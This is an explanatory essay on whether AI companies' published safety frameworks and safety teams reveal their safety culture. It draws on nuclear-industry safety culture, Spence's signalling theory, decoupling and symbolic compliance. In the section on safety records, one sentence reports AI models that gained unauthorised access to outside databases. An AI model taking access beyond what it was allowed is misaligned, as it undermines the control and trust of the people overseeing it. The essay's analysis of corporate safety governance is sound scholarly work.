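# Whether safety frameworks and safety staff indicate an organisation's safety culture

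## Safety culture and the things that might stand in for it

Safety culture consists of the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost or speed. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Airlines, hospitals and oil companies later adopted it, and researchers now apply it to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

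Regulators, investors and job applicants all have reason to ask how strong a company's safety culture is, and most of them have to judge from outside. Anyone can read the safety policy on an AI company's website, and a patient observer can roughly count the people who work on safety. But hardly anyone outside can watch managers choose between the launch date and another month of work when a test gives a worrying result a week before launch. The policy and the staff are safety artifacts, meaning visible products of safety work. A proxy is something observable that people measure in place of something they cannot observe. People were asking whether safety artifacts can act as a proxy for culture long before the AI industry existed.

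### A term from the Chernobyl review

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on reactor safety, introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Use of the phrase spread faster than agreement on its meaning. INSAG returned to it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists cite as INSAG-4. In the foreword, the agency's Director General admitted that the meaning was still open to interpretation and that guidance on how to assess safety culture was lacking.

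INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA panel meant "overriding" literally, and said that a good operator tells its staff that safety comes before production targets and project schedules if they conflict. One of its examples is a manager talking to staff who are worried that safety concerns are delaying a reactor's restart, which resembles the AI company's postponed launch. By 2016 the agency had widened the wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, and ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces that version.

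INSAG also recognised that dedication and a questioning attitude are hard to measure because they are intangible. It assumed, without testing this, that such attributes "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", which an assessor can use as indicators. This is the original form of the proxy idea. Even if strong cultures reliably produce good documents, weak cultures may produce them too.

The panel partly recognised this. It warned that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically", and it expected every operator to read its recommendations and reply "But this is what we do already". It therefore offered the questions in its appendix as an aid to self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. But it still gave documents considerable weight, calling the statement of safety policy the primary indication of corporate commitment. It also expected large organisations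 to have independent internal units that watch over safety and report to senior management, as an AI company's safety team might.

Somebody has to be inside the organisation to answer INSAG's questions about its lower levels, such as whether staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available, and whether colleagues respect a person who is careful. The IAEA sends assessors to nuclear sites for this reason. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they review documents and procedures and also examine employees' attitudes, communication and the allocation of resources. The paper also reports that researchers want audits of AI developers' safety culture to become common practice.

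### What an outsider can and cannot read

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein gave the standard account of why the visible part of a culture is hard to interpret, distinguishing three levels of culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010).

- **Artifacts** are everything a newcomer can see or hear, including buildings, rituals, organisation charts and published lists of values. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a document on managing severe risks that anyone can download, is an artifact.
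- **Espoused beliefs and values** are what the group states that it holds. In that document, OpenAI states that it does not deploy a model above a certain danger threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.
- **Basic underlying assumptions** are beliefs so settled that members no longer debate them. At OpenAI, one such assumption would concern the burden of proof when a model is near the threshold and a competitor is about to release: must the people who want to wait show that the model is dangerous, or must the people who want to ship show that it is safe? The document cannot settle what staff take for granted on that point.

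Schein considers the assumptions the essence of the culture. He describes artifacts as "easy to observe and very difficult to decipher". The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, for example, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Maya ones were both tombs and temples. Schein calls it "especially dangerous" to infer assumptions from artifacts alone, because observers fill the gap with their own experience. A sixty-page safety policy may look like diligence to somebody who has worked under strict regulation and like publicity to somebody who has worked in public relations. Stated values are not much more reliable, since they may describe how people behave or only how their leaders would like them to behave. Hewlett-Packard praised teamwork in its "HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

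INSAG and Schein agree that culture leaves visible traces, but they differ on how much an observer can infer about the culture from them. Schein is more cautious, and this caution seems better founded for anyone who has only the published documents. Schein recommends living in the group for a long time or talking to insiders. Schein also advises looking for conflicts between what an organisation does and what it professes, and then finding out what drives the conduct. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes this advice for the nuclear industry. Outsiders can at least look for such conflicts by comparing a company's promises with its later behaviour.

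People who want to build a safety culture can make the related mistake of treating it as something to install, like an operating system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, repeats the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to see culture this way. According to the paper, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but performs no safety action itself. A company can write an escalation procedure in an afternoon, but whether using it damages a junior researcher's career depends on the company's culture.

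Safety climate, a narrower idea than safety culture, is what employees say at one moment about how much their organisation values safety. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Some writers use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably, but Schein places climate among the artifacts, as a product of the underlying assumptions. A survey is still a proxy for culture, but it has a large advantage over a published policy because its answers come from people who have seen what happens when safety conflicts with other goals.

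### The artifacts of AI companies

The most elaborate safety artifact in the AI industry is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to that paper, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies committed to publishing a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

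Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company describes a way a model could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and names the safeguards required for models above it. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. At the next level, "Critical", it must have safeguards in place during development.

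METR counted how many of the twelve policies contain each common element. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model and could be stolen. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development, the provisions most closely tied to the conflict between safety and schedule. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, and tests that fail to do this can understate the danger. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a firm promise counts the same as a loose one.

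*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI and found a median score of 18%. Its benchmark draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking, and requires more than most companies have written down. Under it, a company should state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, look for dangers that nobody has yet listed, and say who makes decisions and who checks them.

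Besides frameworks, possible signs of safety culture include model cards, safety teams and public commitments such as those made at Seoul. A company issues a model card (or system card) with a new model to describe what the model can do, how the company tested it and what limits it found. Safety teams test models, research safeguards or review decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, reviews and approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds.

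### Where a framework is now a legal duty

Some safety frameworks are no longer voluntary. In the European Union, a provider of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and signatories must supply a framework to the EU AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on its website. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. According to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes and justifies the redactions.

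*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California has legislated for voluntary audits and a register of auditors but does not yet require developers to be audited. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

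New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first US state AI law to require independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Parts of the Illinois law take effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin only on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). There was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws less strict than it.

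### Three claims about artifacts

People who treat a framework or a safety team as a good sign may mean quite different things by it:

1. **Artifacts indicate culture.** Companies that have the artifact tend to give safety more weight when safety is costly.
2. **Artifacts indicate safe outcomes.** Companies that have it tend to cause fewer accidents and less harm.
3. **Artifacts cause culture or outcomes.** A company that adopts it becomes more careful, or does less harm, than it otherwise would.

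Any of these can be true while the others are false. If careful companies write detailed policies because their staff need them to do the work, the policies would indicate safety culture, but a careless rival that copied the text would gain nothing from it. If a law forces every developer to run the same tests before release, the tests might prevent harm everywhere, but their presence would no longer help an outsider tell one company from another.

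An organisation's safety record may also fail to reflect its culture. INSAG expected the two to match "in the long term", and a nuclear plant builds up a long record of unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses. AI developers have begun to accumulate incidents, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases, but their frameworks chiefly address mass-casualty events, for which there is no record to count. A clean history is therefore weak evidence of a good safety culture at an AI company, and so is perfect paperwork. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined three disasters (the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the loss of *Challenger* and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX) and concluded that an organisation can follow its safety processes to the letter and still produce a catastrophe. Cases chosen because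 they ended in disaster can show that this happens, but not how often.

In the 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, David Manheim argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people do not care about safety, as when fraudulent companies pass audits and car makers cheat on emissions tests. Where people do care, audits, standards and methods of risk analysis can help them become safer. The same audit would then have a large effect in one company and none in another, and such measures would mislead outsiders most about the companies that most need watching. Manheim thinks audits can still be useful in those companies by making a lack of safety common knowledge.

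Manheim doubts that AI companies can simply copy the safety cultures of older industries. Airlines and nuclear operators maintain theirs through routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with dangers their staff meet or can picture. In AI, people disagree about what the risks are, and most of the severe ones are rare, in the future, or borne by people other than those responsible. The field also took its habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

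One objection is that a measure that starts as box-ticking may not stay that way. Schein describes a leader proposing a practice that the group tries and finds to work, until after enough repetitions people forget it was ever open to debate. But the group has to see the practice work. A crew can see this when a checklist catches a fault, but a company whose framework is meant to prevent a catastrophe can't tell from a quiet year whether the framework mattered. Schein allows that untestable beliefs can still take hold when members keep confirming them to one another, so a framework could still become part of an AI company's culture, though this depends heavily on who works there and what their colleagues reward. Manheim's case rests on reasoning and familiar examples, and it does not establish how many companies with audits and policies are only box-ticking.

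## When a published policy or a safety team carries information

A company that treats safety as a formality can publish much the same policy as a company that takes it seriously. Publication helps an outsider tell the two apart only if publishing is harder for the first company than for the second. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) for employers choosing among applicants they know little about.

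### Spence's condition

In Spence's model of hiring, an employer cannot tell how productive an applicant will be until some time after hiring them, so it has to judge by visible characteristics. Spence calls the ones applicants can change, such as education, signals. He calls the ones they cannot change, such as age or a police record, indices. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if acquiring it is less of a burden for the good ones, counting money, time and mental strain.

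In his example, low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. Education adds nothing to either group's productivity, but *y* units of it cost a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y*\* then raises anyone's wage by 1. Low-productivity workers will not get that much education if *y*\* is more than 1, and high-productivity workers will if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely. At 1.5 units, for instance, the education costs a low-productivity worker 1.5, which is more than the wage gain of 1, but costs a high-productivity worker only 0.75. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though education did not make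 them so.

The same market can settle into a state where the employer learns nothing from an applicant's education. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer pays the average, 1.5, to applicants who meet a low education requirement and 1 to those who don't. If the requirement is below 0.5 units, everybody meets it, because doing so raises their pay by 0.5. Spence concludes that there can be stable job requirements that "convey no information".

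If education costs both groups of workers the same, an employer cannot tell them apart by requiring more of it. By the same reasoning, a sixty-page safety policy is no better a signal than a ten-page one if the extra fifty pages cost every company the same. Even when costs differ, the signal may fail if the available choices are too far apart. If workers can get only one unit of education or three, one unit is too little to distinguish the groups and three are too many even for the better workers. Outsiders may have a similar problem judging an AI company if its only options are to publish a document that any company could write or to accept a shutdown that none could afford.

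### A document, a hire and a promise to stop

A careless company can write a safety policy almost as easily as a careful one. The careful company has a small advantage because it already runs the tests and can describe what it does. Following the policy is harder, since doing so can delay a product. A careless company can avoid such delays by ignoring its policy, provided nobody finds out. How well a policy distinguishes careful companies from careless ones therefore depends mostly on whether outsiders can detect breaches and impose serious penalties for them.

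A safety researcher's salary is also much the same everywhere, but how much a company gives up by letting the researcher hold up a launch varies. It loses little if it would have waited for the test results anyway, but a lot if it would have shipped without them. A researcher without that power costs either company a salary, and may even earn it back by making the product more reliable. Spence notes that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, safety work that is good for business is still worth doing, but careless companies will fund it too, so it may not distinguish them from careful ones.

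A binding promise to halt development or deployment at a stated danger threshold comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, because a careful company meant to stop there anyway and gives up little, while a careless one gives up revenue it would otherwise have earned. The promise works as a signal only if outsiders can see that the model has crossed the threshold and the penalty for carrying on exceeds the profit. Even then, a company whose models are years away from the threshold can make the promise without giving anything up. Spence observed that a characteristic can signal one kind of ability and not another, and a promise from a company far behind its rivals is weak evidence about its culture.

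Spence's model fits AI companies imperfectly in two respects, one of which makes a published policy less informative and the other more. In the model, the employer eventually learns how good each worker was and corrects any mistaken belief. Outsiders judging an AI company seldom get that correction, because the catastrophes that the frameworks address have not happened. An investor who wrongly thinks that long policies come from careful companies could go on thinking so for years. Spence also built the model for people who look for work too rarely to gain much from a reputation for honest signalling, whereas a few AI companies publish repeatedly under the same names. If one of them has kept demanding promises before, even a statement that took little effort deserves some belief. Its record then works as an index, since the company cannot change what it did.

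### How far a document should move a belief

How much a published policy or a safety team reveals about an organisation's safety culture depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of observing it if the culture is strong divided by the probability of observing it if the culture is weak. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change one's view of the culture.

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 AI companies, of which 300 (30%) have a strong safety culture and 700 have a weak one. 90% of the strong companies and 60% of the weak ones publish a framework, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Then 270 strong companies and 420 weak ones publish, so 39% of the 690 publishers are strong. Of the 310 companies that do not publish, only 30, or about 10%, are strong.

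| What the outsider sees (invented numbers) | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability of a strong culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes voluntarily | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Company does not publish | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Company publishes under a legal duty | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.304 |
| Company performs a costly act | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.63 |
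| Company does not perform it | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

With these numbers, a missing framework is stronger evidence than a published one. This is common with artifacts that most companies have, so they are more useful for spotting bad companies than for finding good ones.

However, a company with a strong safety culture may still not publish a framework. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) models a job market in which some employers have direct but imperfect information about workers, and finds that some good workers then skip the signal and go to the better-informed employers. A careful AI company whose main customers inspect its work themselves might likewise see little point in publishing. If strong companies published with probability 0.75 instead of 0.9, the probability that a company without a framework is strong would be 0.21.

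A legal duty to publish, such as California's SB 53, moves the numbers towards the third row, and so does voluntary imitation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), over half of the frameworks existing by November 2025 dated from that year. Having a framework probably distinguished a company more in 2023 than it does now. The contents may still distinguish companies, because frameworks vary in scope and detail and each clause has its own likelihood ratio. A clause that stops a launch under stated conditions could be informative even when every company has to publish a framework.

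The costly act in the table might be holding back a finished model while a competitor takes the customers. Only 40% of the strong companies in the example do this, so its absence is fairly weak evidence against a company. When a company does do it, the probability that the company is strong rises to 0.63, because so few weak companies do the same.

### Counting documents and scoring them

Many people instinctively add up the good signs, which can overstate the evidence when the signs aren't independent. Suppose a company has published a framework, a model card, a set of principles, a research agenda and a transparency report, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of about 7.6 (1.5⁵), which raises the probability of a strong culture from 0.30 to 0.76 and makes the five documents count for more than the costly act.

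The multiplication is valid only if, among companies with equally strong cultures, having one document does not make the others more likely. That is implausible if one policy team wrote all five, because a company with such a team will probably produce the other four whatever its culture is like. The first document alone raises the probability of a strong culture to 0.39. If a company that has the first document produces each of the others with probability 0.95 when its culture is strong and 0.93 when it is weak, all five together raise that probability only to 0.41. Evidence from separate sources, such as a policy and the testimony of a former employee, is stronger.

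Scoring adds a further difficulty, known as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, uses a criterion that depends on whether a company empowers "an explicitly mentioned" trust and safety team. Before anyone scores companies on this, a company mentions such a team mainly because it has one and thinks it matters. Once investors or journalists read the scores, a company without much of a team has a reason to name one on its website. In the invented example, if scoring raises the probability that a company with a weak culture publishes a framework from 0.6 to 0.85, the likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.06, and a published framework raises the probability of a strong culture only to 0.31.

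Careful companies respond to scores as well, and this may do more harm. A safety team has limited hours and may spend them on a document that earns points instead of an internal test that earns none, so the score can rise while the safety work gets worse. A scorer can resist this by choosing criteria that are easier for careful companies to meet than for careless ones (Spence's condition), but such criteria tend to be hard to check from a website.

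### Formal structure as ceremony

Spence's applicants acquire a signal because they gain from it, but an organisation may adopt a policy or create a department without trying to signal its quality. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue that organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and rules because the society around them regards these as proper, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation without them looks negligent or irrational, and it may lose funding or end up in court.

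Safety is one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. Once laws and professions are devoted to it, organisations need safety rules and safety departments, and they put up No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement" to avoid charges of negligence. Another example is the economic forecast that nobody may read or believe. It reassures investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can use it to show that they followed a prudent procedure. A risk assessment completed the week before an AI model's release could serve both purposes.

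These formal structures often get in the way of daily work. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means separating formal policies from what people actually do. Meyer and Rowan describe decoupled organisations as keeping their goals vague, leaving the work to professionals whom managers do not closely supervise, turning inspection into a formality, and avoiding collecting data on results. Hospitals, they write, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI company might similarly report how many evaluations it ran but keep no record of how often an evaluation changed a launch. Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies help sustain decoupling because they often accept credentials at face value.

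Decoupling should be most common where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan contrast organisations whose output customers can inspect with schools, research units and government bureaucracies, which depend more on the confidence of others. An AI company does both kinds of work. Customers quickly notice if a model writes bad code, but nobody can readily check whether the company has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. On this reasoning, a company could run its product work very well and still be heavily decoupled in its safety work.

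Meyer and Rowan supported their argument with examples and left its propositions for others to test, so their paper does not show how common decoupling is. They expected organisations in the same industry to look similar on paper but differ in practice. AI companies' frameworks are similar, which fits this expectation, but companies that face the same dangers and read one another's policies would write similar documents even if they all followed them closely.

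Lauren Edelman, a scholar of organisations and law, examined how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act in a 1992 article described in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, an introduction to her work. The Act outlawed discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Edelman argued that when a law is ambiguous, dictates procedures and is weakly enforced, organisations create offices and positions to deal with it, and others copy the responses that survive legal challenge. In 1999 she and two co-authors studied grievance procedures, which employers used to protect themselves from liability whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination. Courts could come to treat having a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, though some held the employer liable anyway.

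This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation builds something that shows attention to a law but may do little for the law's purpose. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) identified three conditions that contribute to it: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organisations. Frontier AI regulation seems to meet all three. Developers write their own frameworks, nobody can measure how much catastrophic risk a framework removes, and lawyers and consultants advise on what will be enough to comply.

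According to Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, several branches of US law reduce or remove an organisation's liability if it can demonstrate an "effective" internal compliance structure, although little evidence shows that these structures reduce misconduct. This defence is most valuable to companies that expect to need it. If the structure costs every company the same, careless companies have a stronger reason to build it, and the likelihood ratio could fall below 1, in which case a large compliance department would be mild evidence of a weak culture.

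These arguments do not show what happens inside the organisation afterwards. In a 1990s research grant summary, Edelman acknowledged that existing research revealed little about how such structures shape an organisation's internal legal culture or whether they encourage employees to assert their rights.

### How published words can bind

A policy that began as ceremony may still constrain the company that published it, most simply through legal liability. A company that breaks its published framework may face a fine under SB 53, and customers or investors who relied on a false statement may have grounds to sue. How much this constrains the company depends on how exact the text is. A promise to "take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, and lawyers who foresee liability will prefer that kind of wording. Liability should therefore make specific promises more informative, because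 a company that doesn't expect to keep them takes a legal risk by making them, but it may also make them rarer. A company can also usually revise its own policy. If it can do so without penalty once a promise becomes hard to keep, the promise does little to constrain it.

Publishing a policy can also give people inside the company more influence. A researcher who wants to delay a launch has a better case when the company has publicly said that it delays launches in such circumstances, because she can appeal to the company's word as well as her own judgement. Meyer and Rowan partly explain this effect. They argue that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's formal structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that the resulting good faith is "in no way fraudulent". They add that a unit gains internal power when it does well on the measures that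 outsiders admire. A company that hires a famous safety researcher for publicity might therefore later find it hard to overrule her.

Finally, a published promise gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Critics can point to a test the company said it would run and did not, instead of saying only that it should have been more careful. But someone has to check whether the company kept its promise, and older studies of American workplaces offer some evidence that outside checks can work. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) reports that, in early research, government affirmative action reviews improved the numbers and rank of Black employees, though evidence from after 1980 is sparse. Those reviewers could count employees and look up their grades, whereas an inspector at an AI company would have no such simple count of avoided risk.

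### Where the accounts predict different things

The signalling and decoupling theories both imply that a framework reveals little once nearly every company has one, so widespread adoption doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ for companies that were free to choose whether to adopt one. If frameworks work as signals, companies that adopted them voluntarily should be more willing to make large sacrifices for safety, and their employees should report this when researchers ask. If frameworks are mostly decoupled from practice, adoption should have little connection with a company's sacrifices or its employees' reports.

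The two accounts also differ on inspection. A careful company that wants to stand out gains from letting outsiders check its claims, because checked claims are harder to imitate. Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations which depend on ceremony will try to minimise inspection, both by outsiders and by their own managers. A careful company may also refuse an inspector to protect trade secrets or model weights, so a refusal is not conclusive. That explanation is less convincing if the company shares the same secrets with commercial partners and refuses only the safety auditor.

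If a government then starts to punish companies for breaking their own frameworks, the texts should become less alike under the signalling account, because careless companies will soften promises that careful ones can keep. Under the ceremonial account, they should stay alike, with more paperwork and audits that seldom find anything.

Testing whether a published safety framework binds a company requires comparing the company's conduct before and after publication. Conduct should improve if the framework binds, but not if it only signals that the company was already careful. This comparison can mislead, because a new chief executive may be responsible for both the policy and the improvement. Companies that publish only because a law requires it are a better test, since being careful is not what led them to publish. If they improve more than similar companies the law does not cover, the duty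 to publish is a plausible cause, provided that nothing else in the law explains the difference.

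## Why organisations publish policies and build safety teams

A company that publishes a safety policy before any law requires it may want to attract researchers, reassure customers and investors, influence regulation, protect itself in court, or reduce a risk that worries its staff. It can have all five motives at once, because its recruiters, lawyers and engineers want different things from the policy. Having any of the first four therefore doesn't prove that the policy is empty, although critics often treat it as proof. Motives are also hard to establish from outside the company.

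### Recruiting

Companies seldom admit in writing that a public commitment helps them hire. OpenAI's early correspondence is an exception, though the commitment was to openness rather than safety. On 2 January 2016, soon after OpenAI began, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, one of its funders, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He feared that in a "hard takeoff", a very sudden increase in AI abilities, an unscrupulous group with enough computing power could use published work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", even though sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied that he agreed.

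OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it, to show that he had accepted less openness. Its article ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes the whole sentence from the emails OpenAI posted, and Internal Tech Emails, a site that republishes company correspondence, has the same wording.

Sutskever reasoned that openness helped with hiring, but that safety would eventually require less of it. Anyone who took OpenAI's openness in 2016 as a sign of concern for safety would have misread at least one founder. Still, his email gives one person's view and doesn't show that OpenAI valued openness only for hiring. The founders were certainly thinking about hiring. Emails that OpenAI released later include one from early 2016 urging the organisation to achieve something within six to nine months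 that would make "key talent around the world" take notice. A safety commitment can also help with hiring, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team gave safety researchers another reason to apply.

Such commitments help only if applicants respond to them, and field experiments suggest that they do. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a company hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very short tasks. She asked 434 American workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. To encourage honest answers, she drew a payment at random and gave the job only to people who had said they would accept that amount. Before answering, 342 of the workers read about the company's gifts to charity and 92 did not. Those who read the message asked for 14.0 cents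 on average and the others for 15.8, a difference of about 11% that was only marginally significant. The message had a stronger effect on the best-rated workers. Without it, people with a perfect approval rating asked for about 7 cents more than the rest, and the message reduced that gap by about 6 cents.

The company in Burbano's experiment did not exist, so the "longstanding tradition" of giving that these workers read about was fictional. Yet 46% of them agreed that the charity programme signalled a trustworthy employer. Those who agreed asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't, though this is only a correlation. The experiment as a whole suggests that a message can win over applicants even when it is not evidence about the employer.

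In Burbano's second experiment, 79 freelancers on the site Elance bid for data-entry work for a real start-up. Some of them read that the company sought to have a positive impact on the community and the environment, a statement of intent with no action behind it. Their bids averaged $73.10, 44% below the others' average of $130.59. The true effect is probably smaller. The sample was small, more of the comparison group lived in the United States, and the company's message also included a promise of excellent service to consumers. When Burbano controlled for the workers' characteristics and excluded extreme bids, the gap fell to around $30.

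Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a working data-entry firm and advertised jobs on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They sent each of the 1,103 people who replied one of four emails, chosen at random. Each email offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and two of the four versions added four sentences saying that the firm served charities at cost, which was true.

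| Hourly wage | Applied after the plain email | Applied after the email with the social message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The social message raised applications by 8.4 percentage points, or about 24%, which is three quarters of the effect of paying $4 an hour more. The economists then hired 170 of the applicants and tracked their work for ten days. According to their model, recruits who had received the social message took about 15% less time per task and were about 4% more accurate. They estimate that a firm with more than 411 such workers could recover the cost of a $1 million annual social programme through better recruits alone. The estimate depends heavily on the model and on one kind of short-term work, but it means an employer who cares only about profit could have a good reason to adopt such a programme.

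These experiments varied what applicants read, so they show that a careless company could gain from publishing a policy, but not how many companies publish for that reason. They also tested charitable messages on people doing routine work. A safety researcher choosing between AI companies may care more about the employer's conduct and can ask former colleagues what happens there. The researcher also has much more reason to check than a freelancer on a ten-day contract, because the job may last for years. A company that recruits with a false promise risks losing the researcher once the researcher finds out it was false.

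A company could test whether a reputation for safety affects where AI researchers work by randomly varying its recruiting messages, as economists have done. Outsiders could compare resignations and job moves before and after a company broke a public commitment, but they would have to separate the effect of the breach from the effects of changes in pay, computing resources and research plans.

### Customers, investors and the law

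For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California. Most were formally responsible for ethics, and nearly all named outside pressure as a primary reason their jobs existed. The pressure followed scandals such as racial bias in facial recognition. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". An engineer conceded that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

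The same investor might welcome a policy in the annual report but object when it delays a product. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors in a 2018 financial filing that ethical problems with its AI products might hurt its revenue, so a visible ethics programme could reassure them. But the interviewees also told Metcalf and colleagues that pressure for growth from investors and boards often undermined people who wanted to put ethics first.

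Emails released by OpenAI show that the size of one funding commitment depended on how it would sound. In late 2015, two of the founders planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to provide whatever others did not. OpenAI, which was fighting Musk in court when it released the email, says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

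Technology companies have also used ethics programmes to argue against regulation. At Silicon Valley workshops, Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. But a company that already spends money on safety may want rules that make its competitors do the same. One executive complained to Metcalf and colleagues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by following rules that do not really exist.

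California came to require documents much like the frontier safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. That could be because companies published the frameworks to shape regulation, or because they wrote them for their own use and lawmakers then adopted the closest available example.

One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from engineering managers, who act for ethical reasons, to boards, senior executives and general counsels, who in some countries are personally liable. When the law is unclear, however, even the threat of liability may lead a company to do little more than set up an office. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a social scientist said that unclear law made it harder to get leaders to support her work. This fits Edelman's argument that ambiguous law leads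 employers to create compliance positions, because a position costs far less than letting its holder delay a product.

### Sincere staff with little authority

Many of the people who do this work are plainly sincere. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One man, whom they call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Others described speaking up as a risk to their careers. Product teams were mostly friendly, and one interviewee said that everyone she approached was happy to help.

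The staff's sincerity does not show what their leaders wanted. One interviewee, Ayesha, said that leaders must have supported her team to some extent, "otherwise, the team wouldn't have formed". But they had not given it the time and people it needed, or the authority to require changes before a launch. An engineer who had worked on ethics at another company said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a launch.

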